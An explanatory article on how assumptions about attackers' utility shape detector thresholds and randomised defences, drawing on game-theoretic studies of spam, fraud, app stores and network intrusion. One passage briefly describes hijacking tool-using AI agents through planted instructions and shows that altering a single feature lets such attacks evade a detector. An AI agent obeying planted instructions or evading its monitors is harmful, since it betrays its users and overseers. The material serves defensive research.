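# Attacker utility models in adversarial machine learning: how assumptions about attackers shape defences

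## What does a defender assume about attackers, and why does it matter?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems that have to work while people try to defeat them. Much of it concerns detectors, which are programs that label inputs as legitimate or malicious. An input might be an email, a card payment, a network session or a request to a chatbot. Spam filters are detectors, and so are the intrusion detection systems that watch computer networks and the classifiers that AI companies place around their language models.

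A detector can miss an attack or raise a false alarm on a legitimate input. The cost of a miss, c_miss, might be the money a fraudster takes or the damage an intruder does before anyone notices. The cost of a false alarm, c_fa, might be an annoyed customer, a job offer lost in the junk folder or half an hour of an analyst's time. Most detectors score each input and raise an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The defender can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, but can rarely eliminate both. The best threshold depends on who is attacking, how often and why. Attacker utility models are attempts to express the defender's beliefs about these things mathematically, so that the defender can derive a threshold from them and see how far it would move if they were wrong.

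### The assumptions behind a threshold

The attack probability, p, is the chance that a given input or session comes from an attacker. It depends on where the detector is deployed, not on the detector itself. It also depends on the unit, because one intrusion a day is a large p per day but a tiny p per network session.

Attackers also differ in whether they adapt. An adaptive attacker, which much of the literature calls "strategic", chooses the attack in response to the defence. A non-adaptive attacker sends attacks that follow a fixed distribution whatever the defence does, like a bulk mailer who never checks how much of the mail arrives. The adaptive share, s, is the fraction of attackers who adapt. Anyone who trains a detector on last year's attacks and expects last year's detection rate has assumed, even if unknowingly, that s is zero.

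An adaptive attacker's choices depend on the attacker utility, a function giving what the attacker gains or loses from each attack and outcome. In the simple utility used by Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, an attack v brings a reward R(v), and the attacker loses a fixed detection cost, c_d, if caught. The detection probability is the chance that the defence flags a given input, and it may lie strictly between 0 and 1 because a defender can flag at random. The attacker's expected utility is therefore R(v) minus c_d times the detection probability. One of the paper's examples is the owner of a malicious app, who earns advertising money until the app store removes the app and then loses whatever it would have earned later.

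### Some vocabulary from game theory

When attackers adapt, each side's best choice depends on the other's. Game theory is the mathematics of such situations, and four of its terms recur throughout the subject.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. Two cyclists who both keep right when they meet on a narrow path are in one, since either would cause a crash by swerving left alone. In a Stackelberg game, the defender commits to a strategy first, and the attacker observes it and responds. For example, a town publishes its parking fines and patrol hours, and drivers then decide where to park. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is exactly the other's loss, as in a bet between two friends. Spam is not zero-sum, because the reader loses a minute of attention while the spammer gains a fraction of a penny. An attacker type describes an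 attacker's goals and abilities, which the attacker knows but the defender does not. A car owner deciding whether to buy a better lock, for example, does not know whether a thief will be a teenager after loose change or a professional with an order for a particular model.

### Attacks that follow a fixed distribution

Suppose that nobody adapts. An input arrives with features x: the words in an email, say, or the amount and country of a payment. Past data tell the defender how often attacks look like x, which is P(x | attack), and how often legitimate inputs do, which is P(x | legitimate). Bayes' theorem combines these with p to give the probability that this particular input is an attack:

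P(attack | x) = p × P(x | attack) / [p × P(x | attack) + (1 − p) × P(x | legitimate)]

Letting the input through costs c_miss if it is an attack and nothing otherwise, so the expected cost of passing it is P(attack | x) × c_miss. The expected cost of flagging it is P(legitimate | x) × c_fa. The defender should flag when passing is the more expensive choice. Both expected costs have the same denominator, which cancels and leaves the rule:

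flag x when p × P(x | attack) × c_miss > (1 − p) × P(x | legitimate) × c_fa

Rearranging puts everything the detector learns from data on the left:

P(x | attack) / P(x | legitimate) > [(1 − p) / p] × [c_fa / c_miss]

The left side is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely x is among attacks than among legitimate inputs. The right side is the threshold, which depends only on p and the two costs. When attacks are rare, a tenfold drop in p raises the threshold about tenfold. The table shows this for two sets of costs. Its last column gives the share of alarms caused by attacks, for a detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of legitimate inputs.

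| Attack probability p | Threshold, equal costs | Threshold, a miss costs 500 false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.002 | 99% |
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.018 | 92% |
| 0.01 | 99 | 0.2 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2 | 9% |
| 0.0001 | 9,999 | 20 | 1% |

Suppose a defender assumes that 0.1% of inputs are attacks (p = 0.001). If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally harmful, the defender should flag only inputs that are at least 999 times as typical of attacks as of legitimate use. If a miss is as harmful as 500 false alarms, this threshold drops to about 2. With the same harms and p = 0.01, it drops below 1, so the defender should flag some inputs that are more typical of legitimate use than of attacks.

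It can make sense for a bank to refuse a large card payment even though the payment is probably legitimate, as in an example from Elkan (2001), *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. In Elkan's figures, approving a fraud costs the bank the whole amount, approving an honest payment earns 2% of it, refusing an honest customer costs $20 and refusing a fraud is worth $20. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, and a $100 payment once it passes about 15%.

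Elkan also proved a formula for converting a detector's probabilities from one value of p to another. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of attacks and legitimate inputs gives an email a 90% chance of being an attack, or odds of 9 to 1. If the true p is 0.001, the defender multiplies those odds by 1/999, and the chance falls to about 0.9%. The theorem requires the mix of examples within each class to stay the same when p changes, a condition that non-adaptive attackers satisfy.

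### Rare attacks and false alarms

The 9% in the table is the detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are real. Among 100,000 inputs with p = 0.001, 100 are attacks, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 legitimate inputs, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms are real. Most people asked to guess the precision of a "99% accurate" detector guess far too high because they overlook how rare attacks are, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

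In 2000, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied the argument to computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small site with a few dozen machines, producing a million log records a day and suffering perhaps two attempted intrusions, each of which touches about ten records. That gives p = 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it catches only 70% of intrusions, 58% of its alarms are still real. The false-alarm rate matters far more than the detection rate. If it rises to 1 in 1,000, the site gets 100 false alarms a day against two real ones, a precision of about 2%.

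Axelsson thought that security staff would stop responding well before that point, probably once half of all alarms were false. Nobody had run experiments on security staff, so Axelsson relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Axelsson found that several published detectors had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than the target of 1 in 100,000, though the best performer in a large evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close. The weak point of the argument is p, since Axelsson conceded that the probabilities were subjective and should be measured.

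A detector with low precision can still be useful. In the worked example, acting on an alarm that is real 9% of the time is worthwhile if a miss costs more than about ten false alarms. In *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, Ulvila and Gaffney (2003) applied this reasoning to a detector modelled on one from the DARPA evaluation, assuming that a missed intrusion costs 500 times as much as responding to a false alarm. They found that the administrator does best to ignore every alarm if p is below 6.7 in 100 million, and to treat every session as an intrusion if p is above 0.71%. The detector is worth consulting only between those values, and its best setting changes with p.

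The DARPA test had 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. Ulvila and Gaffney calculated that, at that rate, the best setting catches 72% of intrusions and raises false alarms on 0.015% of legitimate sessions, so roughly one alarm in four is real. Axelsson expected operators to give up on even a much better system. The two analyses differ on c_fa, the penalty for a false alarm. Ulvila and Gaffney keep it fixed, whereas in Axelsson's account operators also learn from false alarms to ignore real ones. If Axelsson is right about the operators, the penalty rises as false alarms accumulate, and the defender needs a higher threshold than the fixed-penalty calculation gives.

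Researchers still test detectors at unrealistic values of p. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents. These agents are language models that use tools such as email and payment services, and an attacker can redirect them by planting instructions in what they read. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share. Abbasi and colleagues also trained their own detectors, one of which had a respectable AUROC of 0.879, meaning that it scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen legitimate session 88% of the time. AUROC does not depend on p, but the detector's precision fell to 0.076 when attacks made up 2% of sessions, or about 12 false alarms for every real one. The same error rates would give a precision of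 about 80% if half the test samples were attacks.

Precision also depends on the legitimate traffic. At 2%, it ranged from 0.039 to 0.117 depending on how many of the legitimate sessions were hard to tell from attacks. A defender who knows p exactly can still misestimate precision by a factor of three if the legitimate traffic in the test set is unlike real traffic.

In practice, p is often a guess. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict a model's unethical behaviour before it happens, uses 8%. That figure is for malicious queries from users, the nearest available stand-in for misbehaviour by models. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) instead recommends reporting precision over a plausible range of values of p. At one attack per thousand interactions, a defence that lets 99.9% of legitimate interactions pass has a precision of only 47.4%.

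A defender can also set a budget for false alarms without estimating p. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the filters that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They calibrated several versions to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. A fixed budget is sensible when nobody knows p and every refusal annoys a customer. But any threshold on the likelihood ratio is the right one for some combination of p and the two costs, so whoever sets the budget implicitly assumes such a combination. If attacks became ten times as common, the decision rule would give a lower threshold, but a fixed budget would leave the threshold unchanged.

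### When the attacker responds

All of these calculations treat P(x | attack) as fixed, which assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector. Abbasi and colleagues made this assumption deliberately in their main tests. In a side experiment, they altered a single feature that the attacker controls, and the detector described above caught only 3% of attacks, down from 77%. They measured only the effect on scores, not whether the altered attacks would still succeed. Even so, a defender with a perfect estimate of p and both costs would have had the threshold in the wrong place, because the attacks no longer came from the distribution used to set it.

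The attempt to build this into the mathematics of classification goes back to *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), which treated spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. The adversary can change the features of a malicious email. Each change lowers the adversary's utility, and getting the email through raises it. In this game, legitimate senders do not alter their emails.

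The classifier in the study is naive Bayes, a standard spam filter of the time. It treats words as independent evidence, so each one raises or lowers a total score, the logarithm of the odds that the email is spam. As in the fixed-distribution rule, an email counts as spam when its score exceeds a threshold set by the costs. The adversary looks for the lowest-cost changes that bring the score down to the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered email is worth. Suppose an email scores 3 points above the threshold, and each added word lowers the score by half a point at a cost of 1. Six words are enough, at a total cost of 6. A spammer who gains 20 from delivery will add them, and one who gains 5 will not. The data the classifier sees therefore depend partly on the attacker's utility.

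The classifier responds by changing only P(x | attack) in the rule, leaving p, the costs and P(x | legitimate) as they were. The new term is the sum of the probabilities of every original spam email that the adversary would turn into x, plus the probability of x itself if the adversary would have left it alone. An innocent-looking email becomes suspicious if it looks just as disguised spam would. Conversely, an email that looks like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate than it seems if a spammer could easily have disguised it, since a real spammer would have done so.

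Dalvi and colleagues tested an adversary-aware version of naive Bayes on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The spammer gained 20 units of utility for each spam message delivered and lost 1 for each word added. For the filter, a false alarm was ten times as bad as a miss. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 of the 481 spam messages when nobody tampered with them, and all 481 when the adversary added words. Against the same attack, the adversary-aware filter missed 93 and raised no false alarms, compared with two for the ordinary filter. The improvement was smaller when the adversary replaced words with synonyms instead: ordinary naive Bayes missed 408 spam messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

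Those results come from a single exchange, in which each side moves once. The researchers also ran the word-adding version for many rounds, and the filter's performance kept swinging between two values. Words that spammers added in one round became signs of spam in the next, so spammers dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and spammers went back to using them. The researchers left mostly open whether games of this kind have a Nash equilibrium and what it looks like, and later work took up these questions.

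The model makes the strong assumption that each side knows all of the other's parameters. The spammer knows the filter's model and costs, and the filter's owner knows what each change costs the spammer and what a delivered email is worth. Dalvi and colleagues thought this was unlikely in practice but expected each side to manage a rough guess. *Adversarial Learning*, which Lowd and Meek published the following year, called it unrealistic to assume that attackers know the classifier perfectly. In the spam experiment, the adversary-aware filter used the same gain of 20 and the same cost per word as the simulated spammer it faced, so its 93 misses show how well a defender does when its model of the attacker is exactly right.

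## What is the best defence against an attacker who adapts?

The spam filter of 2004 and its simulated spammer never reached a stable pair of strategies, because each side's best move undid the other's. The classification game of Dritsoula and colleagues has a Nash equilibrium, in which both sides choose at random. The defender can calculate the exact probabilities from the payoffs.

### The payoffs

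The attacker picks an attack v from a finite list. Legitimate users do not adapt to the defence, and their inputs look like v with a fixed frequency, P(v | legitimate). The defender sees v but not who sent it. A classifier is a rule that assigns "flag" or "pass" to every possible v.

The attacker's payoff is the simple utility described earlier: the reward R(v), less c_d if the classifier flags v. The defender's payoff is the opposite of the attacker's, less a charge for false alarms:

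defender's payoff = −(attacker's payoff) − [(1 − p) / p] × c_fa × (share of legitimate inputs flagged)

The factor (1 − p)/p is the number of legitimate inputs for each attack. At p = 0.2 there are four, so the defender must weigh each attack against the false alarms among four legitimate inputs. Since p appears nowhere else, a fall in p has the same effect on the defence as a rise in c_fa.

With these payoffs, the attacker keeps the reward even when flagged, which is reasonable if detection comes late. By the time a platform labels a fake news story, its publisher has already collected the clicks and advertising money, and then loses credibility and future income. Malicious apps are similar. The payoffs don't fit spam filtering, because the filter acts before anyone reads the email and a blocked message earns nothing. Dritsoula and colleagues themselves rule out that application.

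The payoffs also give the defender whatever a flagged attacker loses. When an app store bans a malicious app, the app's advertising slots pass to other apps, so the store recovers roughly what the app's owner loses. A bank gets no such benefit when a fraudster goes to prison. Finally, c_d is the same for every attack. This suits a ban, which ends all future income whatever the offence, but not a tax fine, which usually grows with the amount hidden.

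Whether the defender's harm equals the attacker's reward matters less. If an attack does more harm than the attacker gains, the equilibrium does not change, because flagging cannot undo the harm in this game, so the harm does not affect the decision to flag.

### Why a fixed classifier is not stable

Suppose a malicious app can show a few hidden advertisements, a moderate number or many, for rewards of 1, 2 and 3. Among legitimate apps, 70% look like the first kind, 20% like the second and 10% like the third. Let c_d = 4, c_fa = 2 and p = 0.2. Then 200 of every 1,000 apps are malicious, and the 800 legitimate ones split into 560, 160 and 80.

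If the store flags only apps of the third kind, every attacker switches to the second, which earns 2 instead of 3 − 4 = −1. The store then flags 80 legitimate apps and no malicious ones. It would do better to flag the second kind, which would catch 200 attackers (a gain of 800) and raise 160 false alarms (a loss of 320). But then the attackers go back to the third kind, and the store has to switch back too.

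If the store flags both kinds, the attackers' reward falls to 1. Catching them there would gain the store 800 but lose it 1,120 through false alarms, so its best response is to flag nothing, and the attackers return to a reward of 3. With three kinds of app there are eight possible classifiers, and at p = 0.2 either the store or the attackers would want to change under each of them.

*Randomized Operating Point Selection in Adversarial Classification* (Lisý, Kessl and Pevný, 2014) describes the same chase for detectors in general. In its running example, an attacker guessing passwords for a server chooses how many to try per second, and the defender chooses how many login attempts per second justify an inspection. If the defender's limit is fixed, the attacker can keep the rate of guesses just below it.

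The attacker and defender do not always keep adapting to each other. If attacks are rare enough, the defender's best response even to the most rewarding attack is to flag nothing, so the attacker has no reason to change. The adaptation also stops if c_d is so small that attackers prefer the most rewarding attack even when they are certain to lose c_d.

### Random thresholds

A defender who flags at random can end the chase by making every attack that attackers use equally attractive. Write q(v) for the detection probability of attack v, and G for the expected utility that the defence leaves to the attacker. Then R(v) − c_d × q(v) has to equal G for each of these attacks, which gives

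q(v) = [R(v) − G] / c_d

with q(v) = 0 for any attack whose reward is no more than G. In the example, each extra unit of reward has to bring an extra 1/4 of detection probability. At p = 0.2 the best value of G turns out to be 1, so the detection probabilities for the three kinds of app are 0, 1/4 and 1/2.

The store can produce these probabilities by drawing a reward threshold at random for each app. With probability 1/4 it flags the app if its reward is 2 or more, with probability 1/4 it flags the app only if its reward is 3, and with probability 1/2 it does not flag the app at all. The probability of drawing a given threshold is the step in reward at that threshold divided by c_d.

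Dritsoula and colleagues proved that for any equilibrium of their game, however complicated its classifiers, there is another with the same payoffs in which the defender uses only thresholds on the reward. This holds because both players' payoffs depend on the defender's mix of classifiers only through the detection probabilities. At equilibrium, these probabilities never fall as the reward rises, at least among inputs that legitimate users sometimes send, and a mix of thresholds can produce any set of probabilities with that property.

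This makes the problem much smaller. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million possible inputs, so there are 2 to the power of a million possible classifiers but at most about a million thresholds.

It also means that the defender ranks inputs by R(v), what an attacker would have gained by sending v, rather than by how much they resemble past attacks. Logistic regression, a standard method that separates two classes with a straight boundary, does not use the attacker's reward. Dritsoula and colleagues conclude that such a classifier is suboptimal, however well trained, unless the reward happens to have the same shape.

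In one of their examples, a visitor can hit a valuable server in any of 100 time slots, each hit earns an attacker 1, and legitimate visitors use about 20 slots on average. With p = 0.2, c_d = 120 and c_fa = 140, the equilibrium value of G is 23. An attacker who hits the server in all 100 slots is then detected with a probability of only (100 − 23)/120, or 64%, even though the attack looks obvious. That probability is enough to make the attack no better than a milder one, and at equilibrium attackers hardly ever choose it. Legitimate visitors hardly ever use all 100 slots either, and a visitor who did would be an attacker with a probability of only about 54%. Since a false alarm loses the defender more than a detection gains, the defender gains nothing at those odds by flagging such visitors every time.

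### Why attackers imitate normal users

So far only the attacker is indifferent. The defender has to be indifferent too, since a defender who strictly preferred to flag v would always flag it. Flagging v gains c_d for each attack and costs c_fa for each legitimate input, and these balance when

p × P(v | attack) × c_d = (1 − p) × P(v | legitimate) × c_fa

Rearranging gives the attacker's equilibrium strategy:

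P(v | attack) = [(1 − p) / p] × [c_fa / c_d] × P(v | legitimate)

This holds for every attack whose detection probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. Attackers choose each of these attacks with its probability in normal use multiplied by a constant, but only among the most rewarding attacks. In the example, the constant is 4 × 2/4 = 2. Attackers choose a reward of 3 with probability 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and a reward of 2 with probability 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. They choose a reward of 1, which the store never flags, with the remaining probability of 0.4.

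The table checks both sides' indifference for 1,000 apps at p = 0.2.

| Reward | Detection probability | Attacker's expected utility | Malicious apps | Legitimate apps | Gain from flagging them all | Cost of flagging them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 80 | 560 | 320 | 1,120 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 2 − 1 = 1 | 80 | 160 | 320 | 320 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 160 |

An attacker earns 1 from any of the three kinds. The store breaks even by flagging the second or third kind and would lose by flagging the first, so neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

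Dividing the attacker's formula by P(v | legitimate) gives the likelihood ratio on the left side. The right side becomes the threshold from the rule for fixed attack distributions, with c_d in place of c_miss because c_d is now what the defender saves by flagging. So adaptive attackers send just enough of each attack to put it exactly on the defender's threshold. A third of the apps with a reward of 2 are malicious, as are a third of those with a reward of 3, so the store cannot use past data to decide which of the two kinds to flag.

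Randomising cuts the store's total loss here from 560 to 360 units of utility. At equilibrium, the 200 attackers take 200 units between them, and 80 false alarms add another 160. If the store instead uses a fixed classifier that attackers can observe, its best option is to flag only the third kind. Attackers then take 400 units, and false alarms again add 160.

A similar result holds in strategic classification, where applicants adjust their features to get a favourable decision. Geary and Gouk (2025) proved in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* that the best randomised classifier is at least as accurate as the best deterministic one, and more accurate under certain conditions.

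### How the defence changes with the attack probability

The formula for imitation also explains how the defence depends on p. Attackers can use each kind of attack, v, up to the point where P(v | attack) equals the scaled normal frequency. Beyond that point, the defender would always flag it. Attackers therefore use the most rewarding attack up to its limit before turning to the next most rewarding one.

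When p is small, the scaling constant is large and the top reward has room for all attackers. In the example, the constant is (1 − p)/2p and 10% of legitimate apps have a reward of 3, so all attackers fit there if the constant is at least 10, which requires p to be at most 1/21, or about 0.048. The top two rewards together have room for all attackers up to p = 3/23, or about 0.130, and all three have enough room up to p = 1/3. Above that, the attackers who don't fit take the largest reward, knowing they will be flagged.

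| Attack probability p | Detection probability for rewards 1, 2, 3 | Attacker's expected utility | Legitimate apps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.048 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 | 0% |
| 0.048 to 0.130 | 0, 0, 1/4 | 2 | 2.5% |
| 0.130 to 0.333 | 0, 1/4, 1/2 | 1 | 10% |
| Above 0.333 | 1/2, 3/4, 1 | −1 | 60% |

Within a band, the best defence does not depend on p, so a store that believes p is 0.15 should do the same as one that believes it is 0.30. Under the rule for non-adaptive attackers, by contrast, any change in p moves the threshold. The attack does change within a band, and the average reward that attackers choose falls from 2.45 to about 1.47 as p rises from 0.1 to 0.3.

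The best defence changes abruptly at the edge of a band. A store that revises its estimate of p from 0.33 to 0.34 should go from flagging 10% of legitimate apps to flagging 60%. At exactly p = 1/3, the two defences give the store the same loss, about 467 per 1,000 apps, because the extra false alarms cancel out what the attackers lose. The store may therefore be indifferent to a small error near the edge, although honest developers certainly would not be.

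Errors that reach well into another band cost more. If p is really 0.2, the right defence costs 360 per 1,000 apps. The defence for the band below costs 440, flagging nothing costs 600, and the defence for p above 1/3 costs 760. In this example, badly overestimating p is worse than badly underestimating it.

Real attacks rarely fall into just three reward levels. With many closely spaced rewards, the bands become narrow and the defence moves in small steps, except at the last edge, where attackers have no cover left. Lisý and colleagues proved that with a continuous range of thresholds, the exact optimum can require infinitely many of them. A finite grid comes close, though, and they calculated that about 120 thresholds are enough to guarantee a result within 5% of the optimum when the cost curves have the usual shapes.

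### Experiments on the attack probability

*Computing the Nash Equilibria of Intruder Classification Games* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2012) varies p in an earlier version of the game. A spy tries to hit a file server as often as possible in five time slots. A spammer, mainly interested in the mail server, also hits the file server with probability 0.1 in each slot. The spammer does not adapt and takes the place of the legitimate user, so a false alarm means mistaking the spammer for the spy. Each hit earns the spy 1, and c_d and c_fa are both 10.

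As p rose, the defender lowered the threshold. The defender's equilibrium payoff fell at first, then climbed steeply once p passed 0.5. The researchers attribute the fall to the growing difficulty of telling spies from spammers, and the rise to more correct detections. They also say the spy becomes more aggressive as p rises, but the equilibrium formulas give this result only above p = 0.5, where the spammers no longer give the spy enough cover. Below that, the spy becomes less aggressive as p rises, as in the app example.

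The rising payoff depends heavily on the assumptions. When every visitor is a spy, the spy hits the server five times, earns 5 and loses 10, and the defender is 5 better off than with no spies, though few network administrators would see this as an improvement. The defender benefits because it gains what the spy loses and the spy cannot choose to stay away.

Lisý and colleagues do let their attacker choose not to attack. In the app example, that option would matter only when p is above 1/3, where attackers lose 1 on average. If they could stay away, detection probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4 would be enough to leave them with nothing to gain, and the store would flag 35% of legitimate apps instead of 60%.

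In their later paper, Dritsoula and colleagues varied the false-alarm cost, c_fa, instead. This is equivalent to varying p, because the two affect the game only through the product c_fa × (1 − p)/p. As c_fa rose, the defender moved to higher thresholds and its payoff fell, while the attacker's payoff rose in steps, which are the same bands as in the app example. They infer that an attacker needs only a rough idea of the defender's c_fa to choose well.

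### When a flagged attacker loses the reward

In the 2012 paper's second version of the game, the defender has paid for forensic tools. A spy who escapes detection keeps the benefit of every hit, but one who is caught loses that benefit and is also penalised for each hit, because it reveals something about the spy's intentions.

This makes a large difference when c_d is small. With c_d = 1 and p = 0.1, the spy in the original version hits the server in all five slots and accepts detection, while the spy in the forensic version attacks less often. Dritsoula and colleagues found that the two versions lead to the same strategies when c_d is large compared with the total value of the hits. The advantage of forensic tools grew with p.

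Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, dropped the assumption altogether. They called it unreasonable for applications such as bank fraud, and let the attacker's gain from an undetected attack and loss from a detected one be any functions of v. For a single attacker type, the equilibrium detection probability becomes

q(v) = [gain if undetected − G] / [gain if undetected + loss if detected]

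or zero if that is negative. The logic is the same as before: the defender chooses how much utility to leave to the attacker, and then flags each attack just often enough to hold the attacker to it.

Suppose the app store could take back the reward from every app it flags, in addition to imposing the loss of 4, and that the store gained whatever the attacker lost. At p = 0.2, the best value of G would still be 1, but the store could achieve it with detection probabilities of 0, 1/6 and 2/7 instead of 0, 1/4 and 1/2. A store that wrongly assumed attackers keep their rewards would flag more legitimate apps than necessary.

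Roussillon and Loiseau illustrated their version with 284,807 card payments that European cardholders made in September 2013, of which 0.172% were fraudulent. They replaced the recorded frauds with an adaptive fraudster who gains the amount of the payment if it goes through and nothing otherwise. Refusing a legitimate payment costs the bank a fixed fraction of its amount. The equilibrium defence flagged a payment of €700 about 90% of the time when that fraction was 0.6%, and about 10% of the time when it was 7.4%.

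The formula gives the fraudster about €70 per attempt under the first defence and about €630 under the second. A twelvefold uncertainty about c_fa therefore covers almost the whole range from flagging nearly every such payment to flagging hardly any, and that much uncertainty is not outlandish for something as vague as a customer's annoyance. Roussillon and Loiseau used only the amount of each payment and meant the example as an illustration, not a system for a bank to install.

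The assumption that the defender gains exactly what a flagged attacker loses is easier to relax, at least for finding a Nash equilibrium. The attacker's loss determines how much the detection probability must rise for each extra unit of reward, while the defender's gain determines how many attacks can hide among legitimate inputs, and therefore where the bands begin and end. A defender who gains less from each detection must see more attacks before flagging is worthwhile.

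### Whether to buy a new sensor

A defender can also use the game to decide whether a new source of data is worth its price. Dritsoula and colleagues modelled a network where the defender counts how often each visitor uses a valuable server over two time slots. A new sensor would also measure the share of each visitor's connections that fail. A high share is a known sign that someone is scanning the network for weak points. Attackers can keep their failure rate low, but only by scanning less efficiently. In the experiment, the scan is worth 4.1 to the attacker with a high failure rate and 2 with a low one, and each use of the valuable server adds 1. 80% of legitimate visitors have a low failure rate.

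The researchers compared four situations. In the first, the defender has only the server count, and attackers know this. In the second, the defender secretly adds the sensor and adjusts the classifier to the attacks seen so far, which raises the defender's payoff. In the third, attackers find out and respond while the classifier stays the same, which lowers the payoff. In the fourth, both sides know about the sensor and play the new equilibrium. The defender still does better than without the sensor, but the attackers' response removes much of the benefit.

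A defender who tests a new feature on recorded attacks is measuring the second situation, which is the right measure only while the sensor remains secret. If attackers are likely to learn about the sensor, the defender should compare the first situation with the fourth, and may find that the sensor is no longer worth its cost.

### The worst-case guarantee

The equilibrium defence guarantees the defender at least the equilibrium payoff against any attack, including attacks the theory does not predict. False alarms affect the defender's payoff but not the attacker's, and the attacker cannot influence them. Adding the defender's losses from false alarms to the attacker's payoff would therefore change neither player's best choice, but it would make the game zero-sum. In a zero-sum game, a player's equilibrium strategy maximises their worst-case payoff, which equals their equilibrium payoff.

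In the app example, with detection probabilities of 0, 1/4 and 1/2, an attacker can expect exactly 1 from each of the three attacks, so it makes no difference whether the attacker solved the game, chose an attack at random or ran someone else's script. At p = 0.1, where the detection probabilities are 0, 0 and 1/4, a careless attacker who chooses a reward of 1 gets less than the 2 available, and the store is better off than at equilibrium.

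A common objection to equilibrium analysis is that real people do not calculate mixed strategies. Dritsoula and colleagues point to studies in which professional athletes randomised much as the theory predicts, presumably from experience rather than algebra. The defender's guarantee holds even if attackers are less sophisticated than this, but it does not take advantage of their mistakes. A defender who knew that some attackers always did the same thing could do better by exploiting that.

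The guarantee holds whichever attack the attacker chooses, but it assumes that the defender has the right values for p, the rewards and c_d. If attackers mind detection less than the defender assumed, the most rewarding attack becomes their best choice again. The guarantee also requires the harm to the defender to match the attacker's reward. When the two differ, the equilibrium still holds but the guarantee may not, because a vandal might choose an attack that earns little and does great damage.

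Under the same conditions, the defender loses nothing by announcing the defence in advance. Roussillon and Loiseau note that a defender who commits first, as in a Stackelberg game, also chooses a strategy that maximises its worst-case payoff. Attackers may know the probabilities the defender uses to randomise, as long as they cannot predict the individual draws. In the game of Lisý and colleagues, where the two sides' payoffs are less directly opposed, the Nash and Stackelberg defences can differ, so a defender has to decide which situation applies.

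It also matters whether the defender will stick to the announced probabilities. In the classification game the defender gains nothing by deviating, since every threshold in the mix gives it the same payoff. For strategic classification, however, *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) proves that, in many natural cases with a single feature, a randomised classifier that beats the best deterministic one is not stable from the classifier's side. A college that had announced such a rule would do better to abandon it once applicants had responded. The paper suggests giving the college only noisy information, so that it cannot remove the randomness. Some jurisdictions legally require admissions decisions to be deterministic.

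## How does the defence depend on what the attacker wants?

An attacker's objective usually combines the reward for an attack, the loss when caught, and what the attacker gives up by altering an attack so that it looks harmless. All three affect the defence, sometimes in a surprising direction.

### Larger rewards

In the app store example, where malicious apps earn rewards of 1, 2 or 3 and c_d is 4, the best detection probabilities at p = 0.2 are 0, 1/4 and 1/2. If advertising rates double, the rewards become 2, 4 and 6, and the store has to double its detection probabilities to 0, 1/2 and 1. It then flags 20% of legitimate apps instead of 10%.

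If rates triple, the threat of losing 4 no longer deters attackers from taking the top reward of 9, because they keep 5 even if they are certain to be caught. The store flags every app of the third kind and a quarter of the second kind, so attackers can expect 5 from either. At equilibrium, 60% of them take the 9 and accept the ban. The share of legitimate apps flagged falls back to 15%, because the store no longer tries to hold attackers to smaller rewards.

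Dritsoula and colleagues found the same pattern when they raised the reward per hit on a server and kept c_d fixed. Attackers moved towards heavier attacks, and in the extreme case they always attacked at full strength and were always caught. The researchers compare this to click fraud, where a website owner can fake clicks on ads for cheap keywords or choose expensive ones and risk immediate detection.

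### Larger losses when caught

In this table, the rewards are back at 1, 2 and 3, and c_d rises instead. The second and third columns show the equilibrium of the original game. The last two show the outcome when the store's gain from each detection stays at 4 while the attacker's loss rises.

| Attacker's loss c_d | Detection probabilities, original game | Legitimate apps flagged | Detection probabilities, store's gain fixed at 4 | Legitimate apps flagged |
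|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0, 1/4, 1/2 | 10% | 0, 1/4, 1/2 | 10% |
| 6 | 0, 1/6, 1/3 | 6.7% | 0, 1/6, 1/3 | 6.7% |
| 10 | 0.8, 0.9, 1 | 84% | 0, 0.1, 0.2 | 4% |

The change from 4 to 6 reflects deterrence. A lower probability of detection is enough to deter attackers who fear it more, so each extra unit of reward has to raise that probability by only 1/6 instead of 1/4. At 10, however, the store in the original game has to flag at least 80% of all apps, including the most ordinary ones, which makes no sense because more timid attackers should not require a harsher defence.

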